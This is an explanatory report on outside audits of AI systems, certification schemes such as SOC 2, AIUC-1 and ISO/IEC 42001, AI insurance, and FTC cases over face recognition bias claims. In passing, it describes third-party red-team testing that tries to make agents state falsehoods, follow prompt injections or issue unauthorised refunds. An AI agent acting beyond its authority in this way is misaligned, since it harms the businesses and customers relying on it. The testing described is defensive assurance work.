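# Outside audits of AI systems and vendors' claims of freedom from bias as corporate risk controls

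## What an AI audit is and who can carry one out

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated claims or criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The term comes from finance, where accountants examine a company's books for people who cannot do so themselves. Regulators, academics, journalists and consultancies now audit software that screens job applicants, matches faces, flags sick patients or answers questions. Vendors, the companies that build and sell AI systems, also give buyers their own assurances that a product is accurate, safe or unbiased, sometimes with test results.

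An employer about to buy a tool that screens job applications may read in the vendor's brochure that the tool is unbiased. If the employer signs, it becomes the deployer (the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions) and will reject applicants based on the tool's output. What would justify the employer in relying on the brochure?

If a vendor's brochure claims that a hiring tool is free from bias, the claim on its own gives the employer only the vendor's word. The vendor may have a test to support it, in which someone ran a batch of applications through the tool and counted who got through. That is better, although the vendor chose which applications to use and which results to mention. In an audit, someone first sets criteria, then gathers evidence by running tests, reading documents or interviewing staff, and reports whether the system or the organisation meets the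 criteria.

Most definitions of an audit include a standard to measure the system against. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define AI auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that refers to "core claims, expectations, or standards". Writers disagree about what else an audit requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, a 2024 paper, reserves the term for work in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a stated outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on. By contrast, Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the MIT Press book, describes auditing to Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI’s black box*, as probing a system without direct access to its internals and inferring from its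 outputs how it works. A newspaper's investigation of a live product fits Metaxa's description well but does not meet the *Framework* paper's definition. For an employer, this means that two documents with "audit" on the cover may rest on very different amounts of access.

### Insiders, hired firms and outsiders nobody hired

The developer's own staff can see the most, because they have the code, the training data, the earlier versions and colleagues who remember why a feature was added. In internal testing, the organisation building or using the system has these people run tests. An internal audit is more formal, with an in-house team checking the work against set criteria. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, collected comments on the subject from industry and civil society. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), it judged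 internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones at that time.

The same agency warned that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and that internal findings change a product only to the extent that management cares about them. The audit team's position within the company also matters a great deal. Diakopoulos suggests that when the product team checks its own product, "evaluation" is a better word than "audit".

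Buyers also seldom see the results of internal audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives this as one reason outsiders put little trust in such audits. BSA, a software trade group, told the NTIA that if firms had to publish their results, they would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. That seems plausible, but secrecy leaves the employer unable to weigh evidence that may well exist.

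A firm hired by the developer or deployer sees what its client agrees to show it. Cen and Alur note that a contract typically fixes the scope of the work and the level of engagement. A generous contract can give the firm access to documents, staff and sometimes code. If the employer hires the firm, the firm gets the employer's applicant records but may still need the vendor's cooperation to learn anything about how the tool works internally. The firm is also under commercial pressure, because the client pays its fee and usually hopes for a good report.

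The European Union's AI Act provides for an auditor with more formal standing. Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Verma and colleagues say these bodies check technical documentation and risk management, and carry out tests.

Outsiders whom neither company controls, such as regulators, academics, journalists and non-profit groups, can also carry out audits. For example, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. These outsiders often have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but not its code, data or internal workings. Some can get more access by law. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, has provisions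 that give researchers special access to data, and regulators can have powers of their own.

These outsiders have no client to please, but they are often short of money and technical staff, and a newsroom may find a scandal easier to publish than a clean result. They also tend to audit systems only after release because, as Diakopoulos points out, they can examine them earlier only if the company invites them in or the law requires it. An employer considering a new, little-known screening tool will probably find that no journalist or academic has examined it yet.

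The labels for these auditors are inconsistent. Cen and Alur call a firm hired by the organisation it examines "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors that organisation did not hire. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on EU audits, calls the hired firm a "second party". *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper, counts an ostensibly independent firm engaged to do an audit as a "third party", but notes that some people would refuse to call its work "external" because of how it is paid. A plainer term is "outside auditor", meaning a person or firm that did not build the system it examines and does not sell or use it, whether or not anyone paid for the work. Businesses ordinarily use "third-party auditor" in the same sense, so an employer cannot tell who commissioned an audit from a vendor's description of it as "third-party".

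### Outputs, process and controls

Audits also differ in what they examine. The most familiar kind examines a system's outputs. The auditor feeds in applications, or collects records of past decisions, and looks for errors or for gaps between groups. Diakopoulos lists the underlying model and the product built on it as separate subjects. This distinction matters for a hiring tool because the vendor may have tested a scoring model, while the employer will combine that model with a cut-off score and its recruiters' own decisions about the list.

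An auditor can instead examine how developers built the system: where the training data came from, whom it covers, what the developers tried and rejected, and what they documented. Output tests are a poor guide to this process. Cen and Alur favour black-box access as the minimum for any audit but concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

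An audit can also examine the organisation's controls, meaning the standing arrangements by which a company catches and fixes problems. The NTIA's suggested audit questions include whether anyone reviews the system periodically once it is in use, whether the company remedies new risks, and whether the system is reviewed by someone with enough authority and no direct part in building or running it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, applies this organisation-wide approach to their safety and security practices.

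A good result for one of these objects does not mean the others would also do well. A screening tool might treat men and women alike in this month's test even though its maker has no procedure for retesting it after an update. A vendor with excellent paperwork and a conscientious review board can still ship a tool that marks down applicants from one group, because nobody thought to check for it.

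An audit's findings apply only to the claims, products, groups and time periods in its scope. Suppose an auditor finds no large gap between a hiring tool's scores for men's and women's written applications. The employer has learned nothing about older applicants, applicants with disabilities, or the video-interview module that the vendor also sells. It also hasn't learned whether high scorers do the job well. The NTIA called disclosure of scope and method critical because AI audits vary so much that readers cannot otherwise understand or compare them. Diakopoulos observes that any audit may miss some effects because they appear only over a long period.

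### What "unbiased" has to specify

The vendor's claim is too vague to test. An auditor would need to know which groups it compares, what it measures, whose applications it includes and what period it covers.

Whether an audit finds bias can depend on the measure it uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that 50 of the men and 60 of the women could do well. A tool that advances 50 of each treats the sexes equally by the share who advance, but it rejects at least ten capable women and need not reject any capable men. Someone who measures how many capable applicants are rejected could fairly call the tool biased, while the vendor could just as fairly point to the equal shares.

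The population tested and the date of the test matter. The vendor may have tested the tool on applicants for office jobs in one country, while the employer is hiring warehouse staff in another. The vendor may also have changed the model since the test.

In American hiring, the usual measure starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a tool recommends or advances. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for the women it is:

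0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that appears neutral. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, and three other federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced.

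The guidelines in the federal code (EEOC, 2024) allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference is only two people and could easily be due to chance. A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,300 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.86, but 700 fewer women advanced and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Unusual recruiting can also distort the ratio, for instance when a special programme attracts candidates who are not typical of their group.

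The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, and leave age and disability to other laws. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies usually look first at the whole selection process. If it shows no adverse impact, they will not normally pursue a single component, such as a screening tool. The tool's ratio in the vendor's tests may therefore differ a good deal from the ratio a federal agency would look at first.

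Even a reliable impact ratio neither proves nor rules out unlawful discrimination. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, forbids intentional discrimination, which can happen at any ratio. It also allows claims over practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of such a claim. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. An impact ratio helps only with the first step.

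The same opinion, issued by the Office of Legal Counsel in June 2026, concluded that the guidelines themselves are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The EEOC has since moved to withdraw the guidelines. In July its published agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and the proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can keep calculating the ratio whatever happens to the guidelines, but it is uncertain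 how much weight federal agencies will give it.

### Reasons to hire an outside auditor

A company may pay for an outside audit because a law requires it, because it wants evidence of reasonable care in case it is sued, or because customers will not sign without a report or certificate. It may also think that its own staff have missed something, having worked on the system for too long or tested only for the failures they expected. These motives call for different audits. A company that mainly needs a document to show customers can make do with a narrow, quick audit, while one that is looking for faults has reason to give the auditor wide access and welcome critical findings.

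## Why companies buy certificates: SOC 2, AIUC-1 and AI insurance

A vendor with two hundred business customers can pay for one examination and show everyone the result, which is cheaper than letting each customer send in an auditor. AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, says outsourcing and the wider use of technology created the need for its "SOC" reports on service providers. In October 2026 it extended the idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answer questions. Its partner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them.

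The joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants review a service provider's controls, with certification to AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Whether it is comprehensive depends on what the examination and the certification each cover.

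### What a SOC 2 report attests

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems against a published set of criteria, the Trust Services Criteria. AICPA opened a consultation on these criteria in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every examination covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately.

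The company's managers describe their system and state that its controls meet the criteria. The accountant then tests the controls, for example by checking whether the company closed the accounts of a sample of former employees on time. The accountant then issues an attestation, a formal opinion on whether an organisation's statements or controls meet set criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the tests and any exceptions the accountant found. Buyers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading either report.

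A clean SOC 2 Type 2 report gives an employer good reason to think that a hiring vendor looks after applicants' CVs, but not that the vendor's tool ranks them fairly. This is true even if the report covers processing integrity, because a tool can apply a skewed scoring formula completely and accurately.

The quality of the examinations also varies. According to CertPro, a trade site, AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work to check whether templates and automation have displaced professional judgment. The criteria may soon change too, since AICPA has proposed an update and the consultation runs until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

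### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC-1 is a list of controls backed by technical tests. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 controls in the January 2026 version under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many call for documents or standing arrangements, such as a plan for handling a security breach, a named person accountable for changes to the system, and logs of what the agent did. Others call for qualified third parties to try, at least every three months, to make the agent produce harmful output, state falsehoods as fact or take actions beyond its authority. For the tests on false statements (hallucinations), the vendor must keep the results and a record of the testers' qualifications and independence, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*.

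Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor first decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit for certification. The vendor also chooses its auditor from firms that AIUC has accredited. The first firm accredited was Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in IT compliance. The auditor collects evidence about the controls and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by the certification company BSI, describes the same split, with BSI assessing governance, policies and operational controls.

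AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses an example to show how the two kinds of evidence fit together. The risk is that an agent pays a refund nobody authorised. One kind of evidence is the agent's settings, which show what payment tools it can use and up to what amount, along with records of its past actions. The other is the result of a test in which someone tries to get the agent to do something unauthorised. If the tester gets the refund even though the settings look right, the settings were not enough to prevent it.

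Vendors often publish the number of tests their products underwent. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for work such as customer support, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of its own AI product, aIQ Capture, which earned certification in August. Those tests covered issues including hallucinations and prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack an agent). The ElevenLabs announcement doesn't give the number of failures or a pass mark, so the total mainly shows how much testing AIUC did.

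Even a perfect score would leave room for failures. If a system passes every one of *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate in situations of that kind is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Had AIUC spread the ElevenLabs tests evenly, each category would have had about 417, which gives:

3 ÷ 417 ≈ 0.7%

An agent could therefore pass all 417 and still fail about 70 times in 10,000 such situations. Ordinary callers are less hostile than testers, which should lower that number, but they also do things no tester thought of.

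The buyer gets a certificate and an audit report. The report runs to 100 pages, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman. Buyers can also look up certified providers in a public registry run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which added AIUC-1 in June. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter. Mindgard, which sells testing for AI agents, notes in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC has published no procedure for when an agent fails a quarterly test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

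Customers should also check that the certificate covers the agent they will use. ElevenLabs tells customers who build agents on its platform that they start up to 75% of the way towards certification, so those agents still need their own certificates. AIUC argues in its submission to the Board that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment has adequate controls. It says controls should be reviewed again after changes such as a new model version, new instructions to the agent or a different customer population.

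### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for certifiers

Some vendors offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, or as well. This international standard applies to an organisation's AI management system, which includes its AI policies, the people responsible for them, and how it assesses risks and reviews and corrects its own practices. A company can legitimately earn the certificate without anyone testing the outputs of the tool an employer wants to buy. Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both certificates, one for the agent and one for the management around it. KPMG has both.

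ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a layer of checking that AIUC-1 lacks. An accreditation body checks the certification bodies that issue certificates to companies. ANAB, an accreditation body in the United States, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that later received accreditation itself.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from EVS, Estonia's national standards body, it adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certification bodies, so that auditors are competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI. iTeh Standards, a seller of standards documents, lists impartiality, conflicts of interest, financing and auditors' technical knowledge among the standard's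 topics. The rules give a buyer someone other than the certifier to complain to if an audit was careless, but they do not make an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examine bias more closely.

AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Its partnership with AICPA may help, since it brings in a profession with its own licensing and peer review. But Zeltser's basic objection is that the same company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

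### What insurers do with the evidence

*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers did not design conventional policies for AI agents, and that disputes over who pays may already be forming. For example, if a company's agent promises a customer a refund that the company never meant to offer, a conventional policy may not address the loss.

Soupel (2026) reports in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance* that commercial insurers increasingly consider a business's use of AI when they set premiums and terms. Rosanes (2026), in *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching*, describes insurers denying coverage to firms with no documented framework for overseeing AI. A new assessment tool from the insurance broker Aon prompted that article, and Aon has an interest in firms worrying about this. A documented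 framework also need not be a certificate, since a firm could write the framework itself.

The ElevenLabs policy links certification to insurance more directly. The company announced that it was the first to go live with insurance backed by AIUC-1, and that certification enabled the coverage. The policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leakage, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. AIUC has claimed that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but that is a general figure from its launch and may not be the limit ElevenLabs bought.

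Here the certificate gave the vendor access to a policy. The announcement gives no premium, limit or list of exclusions, so it is unclear whether the certificate also made the policy cheap. Neither ElevenLabs nor the interview summary mentions discrimination claims among the covered losses, so an employer can't assume that a vendor's AI policy would pay for one.

Insurance also doesn't prove that a system works well. An insurer needs to know roughly how often the system will fail and what each failure will cost. If an agent makes a $200 mistake once in every 1,000 calls, the expected loss is 20 cents a call, and an insurer charging 30 cents a call can profit while the mistakes continue.

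AIUC's founders make a stronger argument that insurance gives the tester a reason to be honest, because claims will cost AIUC money if it certifies bad agents. Zeltser reports this as their answer to his comparison with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The argument has some merit, since a rating agency did not pay when a bond defaulted. But AIUC's stake may be smaller than "skin in the game" suggests. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, and a partner (Mindgard names Beazley) pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are. Heavy losses would therefore reduce AIUC's income and might drive away its partner.

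This incentive is even weaker for bias. A customer who loses money because an agent misquoted a price will probably notice and complain, but a woman wrongly rejected by a screening tool sees only her own rejection and cannot compare it with the men's results. Unreported faults do not lead to claims, so the insurer loses no money on them and has little reason to pay for tests that would find them.

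### Who asks for certificates

Much of the evidence that companies want outside assurance comes from those who sell it. Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI* quotes CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, as reporting "growing demand from major players" for assurance about AI. CPA Canada was promoting a 2025 paper, written jointly with AICPA, on what accountants could offer in this field. Its release also says that many accounting firms are still only exploring such services. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, which draws on the joint paper, reports that many firms already sell AI risk assessments and model testing. These sources show that accountants expect to make money from AI assurance, but they don't measure demand for it.

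The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer's procurement policies and contracts state its audit requirements for vendors. Once a large customer writes such a requirement into its contracts, a vendor without a suitable report may lose the sale, however good its product is. Zeltser thinks buyers' requests are the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1, though he adds that early adopters can also use it to frame the conversation about security.

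ElevenLabs gives much the same reason, presenting certification and insurance as a way for customers to move from pilot projects to full deployment with confidence. It also offers to help them certify their own agents within weeks. KPMG says its certificate reinforces its leadership in "trusted and governed AI". These are marketing statements, and a company that bought a certificate because of legal worries would be unlikely to announce it. Such worries are surely one reason companies buy certificates, since New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools and the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for its tool's decisions.

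Buyers also have reason to accept certificates because they can rarely inspect AI software themselves. The Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's magazine, notes that AI developers seldom let outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free from harmful bias. It proposes an independent assessment to provide assurance that a company's controls are effective. That is sensible, but a report on controls does not directly show whether the software is biased, which was part of the magazine's original concern.

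### From "certified" to "unbiased"

Suppose an employer buys a hiring agent whose vendor has a clean SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and AIUC-1 certification. The agent screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and advances 300 of the men and 210 of the women. Women therefore advance at 70% of the rate for men, an impact ratio (0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7) well under four-fifths. Every rejection message is polite and leaks nobody's data, the vendor keeps its logs, and a named manager approves each change. All three documents can be valid despite the disparity.

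AIUC-1 treats bias as a type of harmful output. The January 2026 list groups it with angry responses, offensive content and deception, and requires third-party testing for all of these at least every three months. A test might well catch an agent that tells an applicant women make poor engineers. It could easily miss the gap in the example, because no single rejection looks wrong. A diligent tester might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or count how many people advance from each group, but none of the 49 control descriptions requires either.

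In the January list, the "society" part of AIUC-1 has two controls, one on cyber attacks and the other on catastrophic misuse such as help with biological or chemical weapons. Mindgard, however, describes that part as covering bias in automated decisions and disparate impact on groups. AIUC updates the standard every quarter and could add a comparison between groups, so a buyer should check the version on the certificate.

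The other kinds of audit can leave the same gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to assess whether safeguards such as bias mitigation are in place, which is different from measuring how well the mitigation works.

Still, there is a good case for auditing controls, since an output test can go out of date with the next update. A vendor with sound controls keeps logs that can be used to count who advanced, repeats the tests after an update, and gives someone the authority to fix any problems the tests reveal. Without these controls, a gap between groups could persist for years or return after a repair. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence that structured outside assurance finds faults. It describes trials of its own assurance framework on systems that included a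 public agency's resource-allocation tool, along with interviews with six experts, and reports early signs that the framework was effective at identifying issues specific to each system. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether certified companies end up with smaller gaps between groups.

How much controls help with bias depends on whether anyone has told the organisation to look for it. Under AIUC-1, a company defines its own risk categories and monitors its system against them. If these include unequal selection rates, the requirement for quarterly third-party tests of customer-defined risks should apply to them, and the certificate is quite good evidence that someone is monitoring those rates. A company that leaves them out can follow every procedure without ever calculating an impact ratio. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board leaves a similar gap. It includes fairness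 testing in its suggested evidence "where relevant", so someone has to decide that it is relevant.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists more specific controls. They include analysing whether protected characteristics are unevenly distributed, checking for discrimination against people who belong to more than one protected group, and considering fairness at the design and procurement stages as well as later. An auditor who checked for these controls would be much more likely to find the problem in the example, or at least to find that nobody had checked for it.

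Even a test that measures the right thing may not justify calling a system "certified". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that the most advanced AI systems are safe, though it still thinks the evaluations are critical for encouraging developers to do better. Testing a hiring tool is a narrower task, and the impact ratio is simple arithmetic. An employer can ask the vendor for the latest selection rates by group, and for the tool version and applicant pool behind them. If the vendor has none, the employer can start tracking selection rates among its own applicants.

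## When a vendor claims zero bias: IntelliVision and Rite Aid

A US vendor that advertises an unbiased product without evidence may be breaking the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, treats a factual claim as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it when making it. This rule applies to software as it does to any other product. In December 2024 the FTC used it against IntelliVision, a California company that had claimed its face recognition software had "zero" bias.

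### What IntelliVision claimed and what it could show

IntelliVision sold mainly to other businesses, which built its software into their own products. Its parent company used it in a home security system and a smart-home panel that people unlock with their faces. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision's website advertised "Zero gender or racial bias" at various times between late 2018 and early 2024, and credited this to training on millions of faces from around the world. In presentations to trade customers, the company claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

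The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support either claim. The company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, then generated variants of the same faces. It had done some testing of its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system, but too little to justify such an absolute claim. It had also not compared the results across demographic groups.

Outside evidence contradicted IntelliVision's advertising. The company had submitted algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, none of IntelliVision's algorithms ranked in the top 100 on one accuracy measure, how often the software failed to match two photos of the same person. Any buyer could have looked this up for free. A vendor with poor results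 can still truthfully say that NIST has tested its product, so buyers need to read the results.

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) explained why he supported the charge about bias. He declined to define "bias" as unequal error rates, and noted that other people might look at the developers' intentions or at how carefully they trained the system. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so in his view it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across sex and race.

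This reasoning could cause trouble for a hiring vendor that calls its tool "unbiased" without defining the word. An employer could reasonably take it to mean equal selection rates or equal treatment of capable applicants, and the vendor would have to support both meanings. Ferguson was writing only for himself, but he drew on FTC policy statements from 1984, and he became the agency's chairman in January 2025.

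### What the order demands, and FTC policy since

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from claiming that its face recognition is accurate, effective or free of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the dates, methods and results, how many images and different people it used, where the images came from, and how it altered them. It must also record any demographic and skin-tone information it collected, and anything that contradicts the results.

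The order does not require an outside auditor. IntelliVision may rely on third-party tests, but its own staff can do the work if they are qualified and objective. The order also sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups, so the company could keep selling software with unequal rates as long as it did not misrepresent them. It does not require refunds for customers who relied on the old claims.

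The FTC voted 5–0 in January 2025 to finalize the order, which lasts 20 years. A violation can carry a civil penalty of up to $51,744, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*.

Under its new leadership, the FTC kept enforcing the basic rule on what vendors say about their own products through 2025. In April it accused Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general content. In December it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the White House had told it to review past orders that might burden AI development. That did not loosen the rule, because the Rytr case was about a tool that customers could use to write fake reviews. Neither case involved bias, and the FTC may now be less willing to bring a case like IntelliVision's,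 because the administration has turned against liability for unequal effects, as the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on the hiring guidelines shows. A buyer would be unwise to count on the agency to check a vendor's fairness claims.

### Rite Aid bought software that came with no promises

Unlike IntelliVision, which promised too much, the vendors that supplied the pharmacy chain Rite Aid promised almost nothing. Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared camera images of shoppers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a likely match. The FTC (2023) sued Rite Aid in December 2023, alleging that this was an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that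 the benefits do not outweigh.

Rite Aid's contract with its first vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the vendor's face recognition. The second vendor described each match as "probable" in its alerts and advised discretion. According to the FTC, Rite Aid asked neither vendor for test results. It ran a pilot in a few shops without measuring how often the alerts were wrong, then expanded to more. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

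Rite Aid also ignored its own rules on photo quality. The first vendor had warned that an entry without a good photo was useless, but staff regularly added blurred or badly lit images from security cameras. One image that a shop in the Bronx added in May 2020 had produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them at shops in or near Los Angeles. Whenever employees recorded an outcome for one of these alerts, they marked it a bad match.

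Employees acting on false alerts followed shoppers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another shop, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photo of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid settled the face recognition allegations, though Progressive Grocer reported that the company disagreed with them.

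The FTC's evidence that the software made more mistakes with some groups is indirect. Alerts had low confidence scores significantly more often in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. The FTC could not give error rates by race because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The choice of shops also mattered. About 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Even an algorithm with the same error rate for every race would have produced many of its false alerts in those areas, and a test of the software alone would not have shown this.

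The vendors' disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid from the FTC. Under the settlement, Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years and to set up a monitoring programme if it later wanted to use such systems for certain purposes, according to Covington's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* (2024). The programme must test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions like those of actual use, and check whether errors are more common for particular groups.

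### How NIST measures errors by group

Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. It makes a false match when it matches photos of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

Developers voluntarily send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photos the developers never see. To compare false matches, NIST pairs high-quality portraits of different people who share the same sex, age group and region of birth, using region as a rough substitute for ethnicity. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the institute sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 of these comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates each group's rate at that threshold.

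*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, analysed NIST's results from March 2025. The most accurate algorithm produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The report cautions that figures for narrow groups are noisy and that mislabelled photos can inflate them. It also cites the chief scientist of one face recognition company, who said that in practice his firm saw racial differences of about 1.5 times. The size of the gap depends on the test, though this last figure is a vendor's account of its own product.

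Tiny error rates become important when software compares each face with a long watchlist. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men on the list. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women and 1 in 10 million between two men, and the software never confuses a woman with a man. The expected number of false matches per search is then:

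Women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2

Men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list walk past the camera, the software will produce about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men, although women make up only a fifth of the list. Some algorithms do not search in this way, so NIST recommends testing searches separately. In NIST's own search tests, the estimated false match rate for West African women was about 4 times that for European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

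### Why a good score may not hold in a shop

A NIST result applies only to the version of the algorithm that was tested. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that a new version of Entrust's algorithm ranked 178th in January 2026 at matching visa photos to border photos, up from 289th for the previous version. Newer versions are not always fairer. The Federation of American Scientists found that racial gaps had narrowed over successive versions of Rank One Computing's algorithm but had widened over successive versions of SenseTime's.

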